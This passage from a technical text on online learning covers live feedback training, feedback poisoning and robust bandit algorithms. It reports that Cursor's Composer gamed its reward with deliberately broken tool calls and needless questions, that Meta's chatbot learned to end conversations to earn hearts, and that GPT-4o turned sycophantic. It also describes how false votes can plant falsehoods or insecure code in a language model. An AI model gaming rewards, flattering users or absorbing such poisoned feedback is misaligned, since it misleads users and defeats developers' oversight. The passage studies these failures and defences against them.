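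Both the holdout guarantee and the log estimate assume that the inputs and correct answers would have been the same whichever model was in use, which is often false. Suppose a company publishes a forecast of how many people will phone its support line on Monday at noon. Before it published forecasts, the line averaged 1,000 calls at that time, so a model that predicts 1,000 would do very well on a holdout set of those days. But customers who see a high forecast call at another time. If one customer does so for every two calls the forecast is above 400, a forecast of 1,000 would lead to only about 700 calls.

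When the company publishes a forecast of 1,000 calls, 300 customers stay away and only 700 call. The company retrains the model on the new data and forecasts 700, and 850 people call. The next forecast is 850, and 775 people call. The forecasts settle at 800, the only forecast that is accurate once published. If each extra call in the forecast kept more than one customer away, every correction would overshoot by more than the last, and the forecasts would never settle.

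Jagadeesan, Zrnic and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Regret Minimization with Performative Feedback*, credit Perdomo and colleagues with formalizing this problem in 2020 under the name performative prediction. Deploying a model θ produces data from a distribution D(θ), and the performative risk is the model's expected loss on those data:

PR(θ) = E[loss(z; θ)], with z drawn from D(θ).

A model affects its expected loss both through the loss it incurs on each example and through the distribution the examples come from. A holdout set collected under an earlier model can account only for the first effect.

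A model is performatively stable if it has the lowest loss on the data it produces. *Nonlinear Performative Prediction* (2025) notes that such a model does not need to be updated again. However, another model might make fewer errors if it were in use instead. Suppose that while model X is in use, X gets 20% of cases wrong and model Y would get 30% of the same cases wrong. While Y is in use, Y gets 10% wrong and X would get 5% wrong. A company that starts with Y will see that X does better on its latest data and switch, which will double its error rate to 20%. It will then stay with X, because Y does worse on the new data.

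To find the model with the lowest performative risk, a company has to deploy models and observe how each one changes the data. Jagadeesan and colleagues treat this as a bandit problem in which each model is an action. The company gets more feedback than in an ordinary bandit problem, because it sees samples from D(θ) as well as the deployed model's loss. It can therefore calculate how any other model would perform on those samples, and is uncertain only about how deploying that model would change the data. If small changes to the model have small effects on the data, the company can rule out many poor models without deploying them.

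The data may also change for outside reasons. *Partially Performative Prediction* (2026) combines the two kinds of change in one online model and points out that convergence to a single fixed model is then not a sufficient goal. *Performative Learning Theory* (Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues, 2026) studies apps whose existing and potential users may both react to predictions. In the worst case, existing users behave as predicted while the wider population does the opposite, so the model looks accurate when tested on existing users but fails on the wider population.

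Mistake bounds against an adaptive adversary still apply when customers respond to predictions, if the sequence stays realizable. Progressive validation still measures each past model on the data that arrived while it was in use, including any effects the model had on that data. Regret is less informative, because it compares the learner with the best fixed rule on the sequence that actually occurred. In the example with X and Y, a company that always uses X has no regret, although it would have made half as many mistakes with Y.

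## Products that train on their users' reactions

Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain point out in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* that most companies offering language models train them on fixed datasets or paid workers' ratings and release a new version every few months. Their company, Cursor, makes an AI code editor and has updated two of its models several times a day using the reactions of programmers at work. These systems are close to the online learners of the earlier sections, but they learn from large batches of reactions, and engineers have to decide how to turn each reaction into a reward.

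### Cursor Tab

Cursor Tab predicts a programmer's next edit. Whenever the programmer types or moves the cursor, the model may suggest an edit, which the programmer accepts by pressing the Tab key. The system handles over 400 million requests a day, and Cursor records which suggestions people accept.

Unwanted suggestions are distracting, so the model also has to learn when to show nothing. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain illustrate this with a reward of 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing. If the programmer would accept a suggestion with probability p, showing it earns on average

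0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25.

Showing the suggestion therefore increases the expected reward only if p is above 25%. Cursor's actual reward also depends on the suggestion's size and on whether the model can go on to suggest edits elsewhere in the code.

Cursor trains the model with a policy gradient, a method that lets the model choose partly at random and then makes well-rewarded choices more likely. If the model shows a suggestion with probability q, its average reward is q(p − 0.25), so raising q changes the reward at a rate of p − 0.25. Cursor doesn't know p, but it can estimate this rate by dividing the observed reward by q, the same importance weighting that Exp3 uses.

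The calculation is correct only if the current model made the choices. If an older version showed the suggestion with probability 0.5 and the new one shows it with probability 0.1, dividing the old rewards by 0.1 makes the estimate five times too large on average. Cursor therefore deploys each new version and collects fresh reactions before the next training step. One cycle takes 1.5 to 2 hours.

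The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and programmers accepted them at a 28% higher rate. For the same number of requests, programmers accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01), so the benefit was fewer interruptions. If they had accepted 25 of every 100 suggestions before, they would now see 79, accept about 25 and reject 54 instead of 75.

This is bandit feedback because a rejection doesn't show what the programmer wanted. The programmer's next edit might, but the reward depends only on whether the programmer accepted or rejected the suggestion. When the model shows nothing, it gets no reaction, as in apple tasting, so it needs some randomness in when it shows suggestions to find out where programmers would welcome them.

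These products depart from the theory mainly because their updates are delayed. The mistake bounds assume an update after every round, but at 400 million requests a day, one version handles 25 to 33 million requests in a cycle. If the ticket router with a bound of 10 mistakes could update only after every 1,000 tickets, an adversary could repeat one misrouted ticket for a whole batch, and the bound would rise to 10,000.

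### Composer

Composer is Cursor's coding agent, a model that reads files, runs commands and edits code on a user's instructions. In March 2026, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues described its training loop in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*:

1. Cursor serves the current version and records how users respond to it. Each cycle yields billions of tokens, the short pieces of text that language models process.
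2. Software converts the responses into rewards.
3. A training program adjusts all the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour.
4. Cursor runs the new version on its test suites to look for significant regressions.
5. If it finds none, it deploys the new version.

The whole process takes about five hours. Cursor tested the results by giving some users the updated Composer 1.5 and others the earlier version. With the update, the share of edits that stayed in the user's code rose by 2.28%, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13% and response time fell by 10.3%. Jackson and colleagues don't give the underlying rates. If 10% of users with the earlier version sent a dissatisfied message and the change is relative, about 9.7% of users with the update did.

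As with Tab, this is bandit feedback because users react only to what the model did. But it has several parts, including written replies, and can take up to an hour to arrive. Jackson and colleagues expect the delay to grow as agents work alone for hours. They argue that the feedback will be rarer but clearer, because the user will judge a finished result. But a single verdict on hours of work gives little information about which step went wrong. The same problem arose when staff marked a five-field form only as right or wrong.

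### How Composer gamed its reward

Reward hacking occurs when a model earns a high reward without doing what its developers wanted. Composer learned to do this in two ways, each exploiting an outcome that Cursor hadn't scored.

Cursor originally discarded every example that contained an invalid tool call (a tool call is a command the model issues to read a file or run a program). Composer learned to avoid negative rewards by deliberately issuing an invalid call when it was likely to fail at a task. If success earns 1, failure earns −1, and the model has a 20% chance of success, a real attempt earns −0.6 on average, while a discarded example earns 0.

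Training can make broken calls more likely without ever rewarding them. Each failed attempt makes honest attempts at similar tasks less likely. Because the probabilities of all possible responses add up to 1, other responses, including broken calls, become more likely, much as in the loss-based version of Exp3. Cursor fixed the problem by counting broken calls as negative examples. In the illustration, a broken call would then earn −1, which is worse than trying.

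Composer also learned to ask needless questions. Part of the reward came from the edits it made, so it could avoid a penalty for a risky edit by asking the user to clarify the request instead. Cursor wants Composer to ask when a request is ambiguous, but the reward never discouraged further questions, and the rate of edits fell. Engineers noticed this while monitoring the system and changed the reward.

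Tab's reward also gives 0 for doing nothing, but that zero is deliberate, because silence does the programmer little harm. A needless question, however, takes up the user's time. Suppose it does 0.3 units of harm that the reward leaves out, and an edit has a 40% chance of success. The edit's expected value is 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2, which is better for the user than the question's −0.3. The model still asks, because its reward for asking is 0.

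Jackson and colleagues argue that live training makes such tricks more likely but also harder to get away with. In a simulation, a model that cheats simply gets a higher score. Real users want to finish their work, so each attempt to cheat "essentially becomes a bug report". In Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, Federico Cassano, the research lead on Composer 2, gives another reason to distrust simulations. He says models can sometimes detect that an environment is fake, and they try tricks there to get a better reward.

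The two incidents give this argument only partial support. It depends on the reward capturing what users want, and in both cases the reward did not. The falling rate of edits warned engineers about the questions, but they could also have tracked that rate in a simulation. Jackson and colleagues don't compare how quickly developers catch reward hacking in simulation and in live training, where real users have to put up with it until someone catches it. The argument is most convincing for tricks that annoy people, because users are unlikely to report behaviour they enjoy.

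### When users reward the wrong behaviour

Meta ran into such behaviour when it trained a chatbot to earn heart reactions, as Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) describe in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*. Users of Meta AI can attach a heart to a reply, but only about one reply in 1,000 gets one. Han and colleagues trained a separate reward model on a million past replies to predict which ones would get a heart, then trained the chatbot on a weighted mix of scores for helpfulness, safety and predicted hearts.

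A heart is bandit feedback on one reply, but a reward model trained on these reactions can also score replies that no user has seen, so the chatbot can compare several answers to the same message. Those scores are predictions, and the training data label every reply without a heart as a failure, even if the user was satisfied and didn't react. The reward model also tended to give low scores to justified refusals, since people rarely react warmly to a refusal.

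Han and colleagues tested three versions on live users, with at least a million prompts for each:

| Weight on hearts | Change in hearts | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

Replies containing "bye" were twice as likely as others to get a heart, because users often give hearts at the end of a pleasant conversation, so the chatbot learned to end conversations. The version that put the highest weight on hearts repeatedly said goodbye to a user who was typing gibberish. Both versions trained on hearts also asked roughly half as many follow-up questions as the original.

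The version with the most obvious reward hacking scored best of the three on the measure Meta was optimizing. Han and colleagues found the problem by reading replies and limited it by keeping the weight on heart reactions low. They suggest that a better method might reward hearts only when the helpfulness score is also high.

In April 2025, an OpenAI update made GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, changed how memory was used and included more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

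A small change in the weights of two rewards can reverse which answer training favours. Suppose the primary reward scores a candid answer 0.4 higher than a flattering one, while users' ratings score the flattering answer 0.6 higher. If the primary reward has 70% of the weight and users' ratings have 30%, the candid answer wins by 0.28 − 0.18 = 0.10. At 50% each, the flattering answer wins by the same margin. Training then pushes the model towards flattery, although both rewards still rank the two answers as before.

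The update's offline test results generally looked good, but none of the tests OpenAI used to approve releases measured sycophancy. In a small trial, users seemed to like the model. The trial relied on measures such as thumbs ratings, preferences between answers and usage, so it was prone to miss the same problems as the new reward. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because of the positive signals from users.

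The release began on Thursday, April 24, and reached all users the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and it changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The trial with a small group had missed the problem, but wide use exposed it within days, as one would expect from Cursor's argument. OpenAI has since said it will treat such behaviour as a reason to block a release, even when user metrics look good.

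The exact cause remains uncertain. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter account from the week of the rollback, attributes the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback. The later account attributes it to several changes and describes this as an early assessment. Neither reports an experiment that removed only the thumbs signal.

### Learning from what users write next

Users rarely react with a heart or thumb, and these reactions carry little information. Their next message often carries much more, for instance when they point out an error or ask for a shorter answer. Such a message can reveal part of the right answer, so it falls between bandit feedback and full information.

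Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, use these messages without converting them into a reward. Suppose a user asks for only "yes" or "no", the model adds an explanation, and the user complains. The method shows the complaint to the same model and recalculates how likely it would have been to write each word of its original answer. The training signal for each word is

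ln(probability with the complaint / probability without it).

If the probability of an unnecessary word falls from 0.5 to 0.05, the signal is ln 0.1, or about −2.3, and training makes the word less likely in future. If the user has only changed the subject, the probabilities barely change, so the model learns almost nothing.

Kleine Buening and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on 14,000 real conversations in which users had given some sign of feedback. They then repeated the training with 14,000 conversations chosen at random:

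| Benchmark | Before training | Conversations with feedback | Random conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| General chat (AlpacaEval 2.0) | 49.3 | 51.9 | 50.7 |
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 83.9 | 85.0 | 84.5 |
| Hard maths and coding (ArenaHard-v2) | 14.0 | 15.5 | 13.4 |
| Creative writing (ArenaHard-v2) | 13.7 | 16.2 | 14.0 |
| Knowledge (MMLU-Pro) | 62.5 | 63.3 | 62.4 |

The gains are modest, and most of them shrink or disappear without the filter, which keeps only about 3% of conversations. The users had been talking to older OpenAI models, so the training used old logs rather than a live loop. In a simulated live loop, a smaller model quickly adapted to one user's preferred style. After 50 exchanges, a judge preferred its answers to the original model's more than 85% of the time. Kleine Buening and colleagues warn that the method cannot distinguish well-meant feedback from attempts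 to steer the model towards unsafe behaviour.

Even sincere feedback can reinforce bad behavior. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, found that requests that led to praise were slightly more toxic than average. Some users were thanking a model for complying with a request it should have refused. Feedback is also hard to identify. GPT-4o-mini was right only 55% of the time when it labeled every user message after the first as positive feedback, negative feedback or neither.

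Liu and colleagues then tested whether the content of complaints helps in training. They had a stronger model rewrite answers that users had disliked, with or without access to the complaints, and trained a weaker model, Vicuna-7B, on the rewritten answers. On a benchmark of short questions, Vicuna scored 6.86 when the rewrites used complaints from the WildChat collection and 6.38 when they didn't. On a harder benchmark, it scored 23.4 with the complaints and 28.0 without them, compared with 26.0 before training.

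Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) dispute the conclusion that such feedback is too noisy to be useful. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, they had models revise answers that real users had criticized. A large model fixed the problem in 89% of cases when given the criticism and 70% without it. For a small model, the figures were 53% and 26%. In cases where only the revision made with feedback had fixed the problem, a language model asked to pick the better answer chose that revision only 34% of the time for the large model and 54% for the small one. Benchmarks that use language models as judges, as Liu and colleagues' did, may therefore miss real improvements.

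However, Don-Yehiya and colleagues also relied on a language model to judge whether a revision had fixed the problem. On the real conversations, its agreement with human annotators was weak, at 0.24 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The evidence is firmer for errors they had inserted themselves, where agreement was 0.81. On those errors, simulated feedback raised the small model's success rate from 43% to 78% and the large model's from 86% to 96%. These experiments show that feedback helps a model revise an answer, but that doesn't guarantee that training on the feedback will improve its answers to other people.

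Much feedback shouldn't affect other people's answers. Don-Yehiya and colleagues judged that only 47.9% of the criticisms would apply to everyone who asked the same question. If one user asks for a pasta recipe and then says it should be vegan, the model shouldn't make every pasta recipe vegan. *Different Feedback, Different Updates* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2026) splits each message into parts. Corrections that any valid answer must satisfy change the model's default behaviour. Optional preferences train a second component, which decides case by case whether to refine an answer, and unrelated requests have no effect.

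### Changed weights, saved notes and recorded use

A product can also adapt without changing its model's weights, by saving notes about past conversations and showing them to the model later. This still counts as learning in the prediction game, because the system's answers change in response to feedback. New weights affect everyone who uses that version, whereas notes affect only the conversations in which the system retrieves them. Notes can still do harm. For example, OpenAI found that ChatGPT's memory of a user sometimes made sycophancy worse, though the company had no evidence of a broad effect.

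Notes also take up space in the limited amount of text a model can consider at once. In *Online Experiential Learning for Language Models* (Dong, Ye and colleagues, 2026), models wrote down lessons from simple text games whose rules they had to discover. They played better as the notes accumulated, but the improvement eventually levelled off. Training the model to behave as if it had the notes, even when it couldn't see them, raised performance further. The improved model could then play again and write better notes.

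*CLaaS* (Fallah, Naihin and colleagues, 2026) compared the two approaches more directly. Over a sequence of 100 scenarios, a model had to keep following a set of complex rules while another model tried to talk it out of them. The first model succeeded 27.2% of the time with no adaptation and 24.1% when it could see examples from earlier scenarios. Updating its weights raised this to between 43.9% and 75.2%, depending on the training method. The system reused recent attempts for several updates to learn more from each one, but with one of the methods, training became unstable when attempts were kept for more than about 25 updates. An automatic checker supplied the rewards, so the experiment doesn't show how well the approach would work with feedback from real users.

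Companies may also save records of use for a later training run, a much slower loop than Composer's. Cursor (2026) announced in August that SpaceX had acquired it, and Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX’s Grok Build* that the product is now called Grok Build. xAI's model card for Grok 4.6, released that August, discloses supplemental training on anonymized data from Cursor users' work. xAI's *Public summary of training content for Grok 4.5*, updated for the newer model, includes these data in the additional training that turned Grok 4.5 into Grok 4.6. Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.6* describes training on model-generated examples and a wide range of tasks, but mentions no live loop like Composer's.

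Cognition, which makes coding agents, describes a feedback loop that includes its engineers. When they realized an agent lacked efficient tools for finding definitions in code, they added those tools to both the product and the training environment, then retrained the model. Outsiders often cannot tell which kind of loop a company uses. In December 2025, Stanford CRFM's *xAI Transparency Report* gave xAI a score of 0 for disclosing which usage data it trains on.

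## Users who falsify or game the feedback

Composer and Meta's chatbot learned to exploit users' sincere reactions. Users can also exploit the learner, by sending feedback they know to be false or by changing what they submit until they get the answer they want. An early case was Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter in March 2016 and withdrew within a day, after users got it to post racist messages.

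### What exposes a live learner

Five conditions make a live learner exploitable, and each belongs to one step of the prediction game.

| Condition | Step | After the company freezes the model |
|---|---|---|
| Outsiders choose the inputs | 1 | Remains |
| Outsiders can observe the predictions | 2 | Remains |
| Outsiders supply the feedback | 3 | Ends |
| False reports look like honest ones | 3 | Matters only for data from before the freeze |
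| An update changes the answers everyone gets | 4 | Ends |

Freezing a model stops one user from changing the answers that others receive, but users can still probe it for errors, and those errors become permanent. A spammer who finds a wording that a frozen filter misses can use it indefinitely, whereas a learner with a mistake bound would eventually block it.

False reports can be very hard to recognize. *Beyond Reward Suppression* (Zeng, Poon and colleagues, 2026) cites Amazon sellers who recruited reviewers through private Facebook groups and refunded their purchases in return for five-star reviews. Those reviewers had bought the product, so a check for genuine purchases would not have caught them.

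### The price of a false report

Filmus and colleagues proved a mistake bound of order k(log_k n + r) for randomized learners with n rules, which can be used to estimate the harm from false reports. If one rule is right about every ticket, r is the number of false reports. With k = 10 departments, each false report adds about 14 expected mistakes to the bound, and an adaptive adversary can force at least 4.5, so the harm is on the order of 10 mistakes per false report.

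A single false report can lead to many misdirected tickets, as a simple case shows. Suppose every ticket belongs to the same department, and a saboteur there can click "wrong department" on up to r correctly routed tickets. The router may then receive only "wrong department" reports until it has tried the right department r + 1 times. Since any of the ten departments could be the right one, a deterministic router may first have to try each of the other nine r + 1 times. It therefore misdirects up to 9(r + 1) tickets, which is nine with no false reports, 18 if one is possible, and nine more for each additional one. A router that makes no allowance for false reports can do far worse, because a single one makes it rule out the right department permanently.

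These mistake counts per lie are upper bounds. If the feedback has already ruled out every other department for password tickets, one more false click about them changes nothing. The number of mistakes a lie can add also depends on whether the saboteur reacts to the router. If the saboteur decides in advance which C tickets to lie about and which department to pretend is right, Exp4's regret bound of about 6,900 over 100,000 tickets still holds when measured against the falsified labels. The right rule appears to make C mistakes, and the lies conceal at most C of the router's real ones, so the router misdirects at most 6,900 + 2C tickets on average. Each lie then adds only two mistakes to the bound, however many departments there are. Filmus and colleagues' result for constant rules and an oblivious adversary is similar, with mistakes growing as k + r instead of kr.

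The bound is useful only while false reports are rare. If 10% of 100,000 reports are false, it exceeds the number of tickets. It also counts a mistake whenever the feedback is "wrong", so the real number of mistakes can be up to r higher if users falsely report "right". Most saboteurs want one particular outcome, such as more customers for their own product, and a count of mistakes doesn't measure whether they get it.

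### Steering a bandit algorithm

Research on corrupted bandits studies this kind of attacker. In *Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Bandits*, Jun, Ma and colleagues (2018) model an attacker who sees the reward after the learner chooses an action and may alter it before the learner sees it. The attacker wants to make the learner choose an inferior target action almost all the time.

The attacker leaves the target action's rewards alone and lowers the others just enough to make their averages look worse than the target's. The learner then rarely chooses those other actions, so the attacker rarely has to intervene. Jun and colleagues prove that the total change in rewards over T rounds needs to grow only as log T. They attack two standard algorithms: ε-greedy, and UCB (upper confidence bound), which adds a bonus to each action's average reward and picks the action with the highest total. The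 bonus shrinks as the action is tried more often.

In one of their simulations, the better of two actions earned 0.1 more on average, and ε-greedy explored with probability 1/t in round t. It therefore explored in about 10 of 10,000 rounds and tried the better action in about five of those. Under attack, ε-greedy chose the worse action in 9,994 of the 10,000 rounds, compared with six without an attack. UCB chose the worse action in all but two of 10 million rounds, compared with 156 without an attack. *Near Optimal Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Bandits and Defenses with Smoothed Responses* (2020) proves that no attack on ε-greedy can succeed with much less total change to the rewards.

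Algorithms such as Exp3, which make no assumption about where rewards come from, are also vulnerable. Their guarantee compares the learner with the best action according to the rewards the learner received. If an attacker alters those rewards so that a target action looks best, a learner with low regret will choose that action nearly always. *Adversarial Attacks on Adversarial Bandits* (2023) shows that this works against any algorithm whose average regret tends to zero, and that the total change in rewards becomes negligible relative to the number of rounds T.

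Jun and colleagues let the attacker lower a reward by any amount, but a customer can't rate a product below the minimum score. *Practical Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Bandits via Fake Data Injection* (Zeng, He and colleagues, 2025) shows that an attack can succeed with a limited number of fake ratings within the normal range. In *Beyond Reward Suppression*, the attacker can add such ratings only before launch, to the records the company uses to initialize its algorithm. All later feedback is genuine.

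Suppose a company uses UCB to choose among 10 stock replies for 10 million customers, and an attacker wants it to send a reply that works for half of them, while the other nine work better. If the company launches with only a handful of genuine ratings, about 145 fake failures for each better reply keep that reply's average plus exploration bonus below 50% for all 10 million rounds. About 1,300 fake ratings can therefore stop UCB from ever sending a better reply and collecting the evidence that would correct the error.

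The attack needs many more fake ratings if the target almost never works. The attacker then has to praise the target as well as criticize its competitors, and genuine failures gradually dilute the praise. Zeng and colleagues calculate the mix that needs the fewest fake ratings, in which two-thirds go to the target. For 10 million customers, their formula gives about 600,000 fake ratings, or 6% of the number of customers. With T customers, the number of fake ratings grows roughly as T^(2/3), so this percentage falls as the business grows.

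### What robust algorithms guarantee

A learner that expects some falsification can allow for it. Wang, Zuo and colleagues (2024), in *Stochastic Bandits Robust to Adversarial Attacks*, analyse a method for a company that knows a limit C on the total change in rewards:

1. Try every remaining action equally often.
2. After N tries each, give each average its usual margin of error plus C/N, the most that the attacker can have shifted it.
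3. Drop an action only if its average is more than two such margins below the best one.
4. Repeat with the actions that remain.

If an action's average reward is Δ lower than the best one's, the extra margin may lead the learner to try it about 4C/Δ times. Each try loses Δ, so the attack causes a loss of about 4C per inferior action, regardless of Δ. With 10 replies and 100 falsified results, that is at most about 3,600 lost successes. Wang and colleagues prove that no algorithm can improve on a loss of order KC, where K is the number of actions. This is because an attacker can make the best reply look useless for its first 100 tries, so the learner has to give the other nine a similar chance.

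Companies seldom know C, and without it, Wang and colleagues' guarantee has a term of order KC² instead of KC, along with the usual √(KT). They also adapt an earlier result showing that an algorithm that performs well in normal conditions is easier to attack. If its regret without an attacker is R, an attack of about size R can make it lose a constant share of all rounds. *Nearly Minimax Optimal Regret for Adversarial Linear Bandits with Strong Corruptions*, a 2026 paper on rewards that are weighted sums of an action's features, still assumes that C is known.

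With the same budget, an attacker who has to falsify rewards before seeing the learner's choice can do only about 1/K as much damage as one who sees the choice first, where K is the number of actions. To make the best action look bad, the first attacker must change that action's reward in every round, including rounds when the learner chooses something else. Randomizing choices therefore protects the learner only from people who can't see the choice before they report. Product feedback usually comes from people who can, such as someone who rates a chatbot's answer after reading it.

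In the simulations in *Robust Thompson Sampling Algorithms Against Reward Poisoning Attacks* (2024), an attacker who changed the rewards by a total of 25 kept ordinary UCB and Thompson sampling from choosing the best action in most rounds. The robust versions recovered after an initial period.

### False votes on a language model

Language models have far more possible answers than these bandits have arms, and training on one answer also changes others. In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) tested whether one ordinary user could plant false information using only prompts and votes. This user could not write the model's answers, edit the training data or see inside the model.

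Most of the results are for Zephyr-7B-beta, a small open model, with a second 7-billion-parameter model as a check. The training set had 2,000 examples, of which 10% came from the attacker and the rest from a public collection of preference data. The main training method was KTO, which learns from separate positive and negative votes. After training, the model gave the attacker's false or unsafe answer at these rates:

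| Subject | Multiple-choice questions | Open-ended questions |
|---|---|---|
| Invented animals | 51–65% | No effect found |
| False financial news | 80.7% | No effect found |
| Insecure code | 53% | 60% |

Before training, the multiple-choice rates were 5% for the invented animals and 34% for the financial news. An attacker with privileged access, who could write training examples directly, reached 97% on multiple-choice questions and 93% on open-ended ones. The attacks hardly changed the model's general ability. On a short test of knowledge across many subjects, it scored 63.2% before the privileged attack and 62.9% after it, and it stayed at around 60% after the attack by an ordinary user.

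The number of false votes mattered more than their share. For the financial news, 100 poisoned examples had a statistically significant effect, and the success rate was still 73% when they were mixed with 10,000 ordinary ones. Hillel and colleagues suggest that honest votes on other subjects do little to cancel consistent false votes on one subject. The second term of the mistake bound likewise depends on the number of false reports, not on their share of the traffic.

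The multiple-choice figures probably overstate the danger, because each question offers the false answer as one of two options. In open-ended answers about invented animals and financial news, the model reverted to its original answers even when 40% of 5,000 examples were poisoned. A preliminary run with 5,000 poisoned examples out of 10,000 produced false answers 16% of the time. Insecure code was easier to induce, perhaps because the model could already produce the pattern and training only had to make it more likely. The attack was also much weaker with DPO, a method that learns from pairs of better and worse answers. The rates were about 11% for multiple-choice questions and 5% for open-ended ones, although Hillel and colleagues call the two methods' results comparable.

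The experiment tests the attack on a simulated feedback pipeline. Commercial providers may filter votes in ways that outsiders can't test, and they train much larger models. One person would also struggle to supply 10% of the votes on a popular product. But votes can be scarce. If only one reply in 1,000 gets a heart, as at Meta, 100 false hearts would equal the number of honest ones on 100,000 replies.

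### People who change their own inputs

People can influence a decision without sending any feedback, by changing the information the system uses. Ashkezari and Ben-David (2026), in *Online Learning with Improving Agents*, give the example of people who join a gym because a life insurer's algorithm treats membership as a sign of health. Those who never go have gamed the rule, but those who start to exercise become healthier, so the better rate may be correct for them.

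Whether users respond to a rule by improving or by faking improvement can decide whether the task is learnable. Suppose an online marketplace approves sellers, and there are unlimited types of seller, any of which may be reliable or not. If the marketplace has no further information, an adversary can force a mistake on every new type. Now suppose any seller can complete a training course that always makes them reliable. If the marketplace approves only sellers who have completed it, they all take the course and the marketplace makes no mistakes. But if sellers can buy the certificate without taking the course, the same rule approves everyone, and each approval of an unreliable seller is a mistake.

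For genuine improvement, Ashkezari and Ben-David find the exact mistake bound for deterministic learners. They assume that the learner sees each person's current features, announces a rule, and then judges the person after any change. Each node in their version of the mistake tree has one edge for the case where the person already qualifies, and one for each option open to that person, including no change, for the case where that option isn't good enough. As before, the bound is the depth of the deepest tree that H shatters, but paths may differ in length, so depth is the length of the shortest path. In the marketplace, no rule in H calls a trained seller unreliable, so the adversary cannot complete one level of the tree.

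Allowing people to improve never raises the worst-case mistake bound. The learner can judge each person as they are and offer nothing for any change, so nobody has a reason to change and the ordinary bound L applies. When there are k possible grades and the learner is told only whether its grade was right, the bound grows by a factor of at most order Dk log k, where D is the largest number of options available to any one person.

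Ashkezari and Ben-David credit Ahmadi, Yang and Zhang with finding a similar dimension in 2024 for gaming, where the change doesn't affect the right answer. That dimension determines the optimal mistake bound when there are two labels. The two kinds of tree have the same shape but differ in which paths a rule can satisfy.

The results on improvement require a perfect rule in H and a learner that knows every option open to each person. They also don't account for the effort that a rule demands. In the marketplace, sellers who were already reliable have to take the course too, yet the mistake count is still zero. Ashkezari and Ben-David leave open the trade-off between accuracy and this burden.

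### Limiting the damage

The direct defence against false reports is to cap how many reports each account can contribute. The number of false reports, r, then can't exceed the cap times the number of hostile accounts. If each account could contribute only 10 votes to a training run, the 100 examples that had a measurable effect in Hillel and colleagues' experiment would require 10 accounts. That is a modest obstacle for anyone willing to open more accounts or pay reviewers, and the cap also discards information from honest users who give a lot of feedback.

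Delaying updates gives the company time to inspect the feedback and keeps attackers from quickly seeing what effect their reports had. Delay alone would not have stopped the attack on Zephyr, which worked through a single batch of votes, or Zeng and colleagues' attack, which ends before launch. Delay also lets genuine errors persist. Updating the router only once every 1,000 tickets raised its mistake bound from 10 to 10,000. Cursor's cycles of two to five hours leave little time for people to review the data.

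Checks before release work only if they cover what the attacker changed. A general test of ability would have missed the false claims Zephyr had learned, because its score barely changed. Insecure code is easier to catch because a company can scan the model's output for known flaws, as Hillel and colleagues did to measure how well their attack worked. A false claim about an obscure subject is harder to catch because the company would have to think to ask about that subject.

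It is sometimes possible to prove a limit on the damage without knowing the attack. Bose, Lessard and colleagues (2025), in *Keeping up with dynamic attackers*, consider a learner that updates its parameters θ after every data point. Each point comes from an attacker with probability ε. The attacker sees everything the learner has done and may choose any value from a permitted range. Let g(θ) be the attacker's gain when the parameters are θ, and let θ′ be the parameters after the next update. For any function λ, the attacker's long-run average gain is at most

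the largest value, over all θ and all permitted data points, of E[λ(θ′)] + g(θ) − λ(θ).

The proof works because, over many rounds, each λ(θ′) cancels the λ(θ) of the next round, leaving only the gains. The defender can try different functions λ to find the lowest ceiling.

Suppose a company estimates the share of satisfied customers from ratings of 0 or 1, and after each rating z it replaces its estimate θ with (1 − η)θ + ηz. The true share is 60%, and attackers who want the estimate as high as possible supply 2% of the ratings. With g(θ) = θ and λ(θ) = θ/η, every term containing θ cancels, so the estimate averages at most 0.98 × 0.6 + 0.02 × 1 = 0.608, or 60.8%, however the attackers time their ratings.

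Bose and colleagues compute such certificates for estimating averages and for classifiers with a flat boundary, and use them to choose how much noise or other restraint to add to the learner. More restraint lowers the worst-case damage but can also make the learner less accurate when nobody attacks. They leave other kinds of model to future work, so the method does not yet protect a language model trained on votes. The certificate is also computed for an assumed share of data from attackers. If attackers open enough accounts to supply 20% of the ratings, the ceiling in the example rises to 68%.

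## Mistakes that cannot be undone

Suppose the router starts with 2,097,152 rules (2^21) instead of 1,024, so its mistake bound under full information is 21. Twenty of those mistakes might each do one unit of harm. The other might leave a report of an overheating battery in the billing queue until the battery starts a fire, which does a million units of harm. The 20 ordinary mistakes then account for 0.002% of the total. A better algorithm with a bound of 11 mistakes might prevent only ten units of harm. The bound of 21 mistakes guarantees only that the total is at most 21 million units.

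Regret bounds have the same weakness. Hedge's bound assumes that every loss lies between 0 and 1. If losses can be as large as B, the bound is B times higher. With 10 replies, 100,000 customers and a B of one million, it rises from 339 to 339 million, which equals the harm from 339 fires. Exp3's bound allows 3,980 fires. The average regret per customer still approaches zero as T grows, but the number of fires the bound allows grows with √T.

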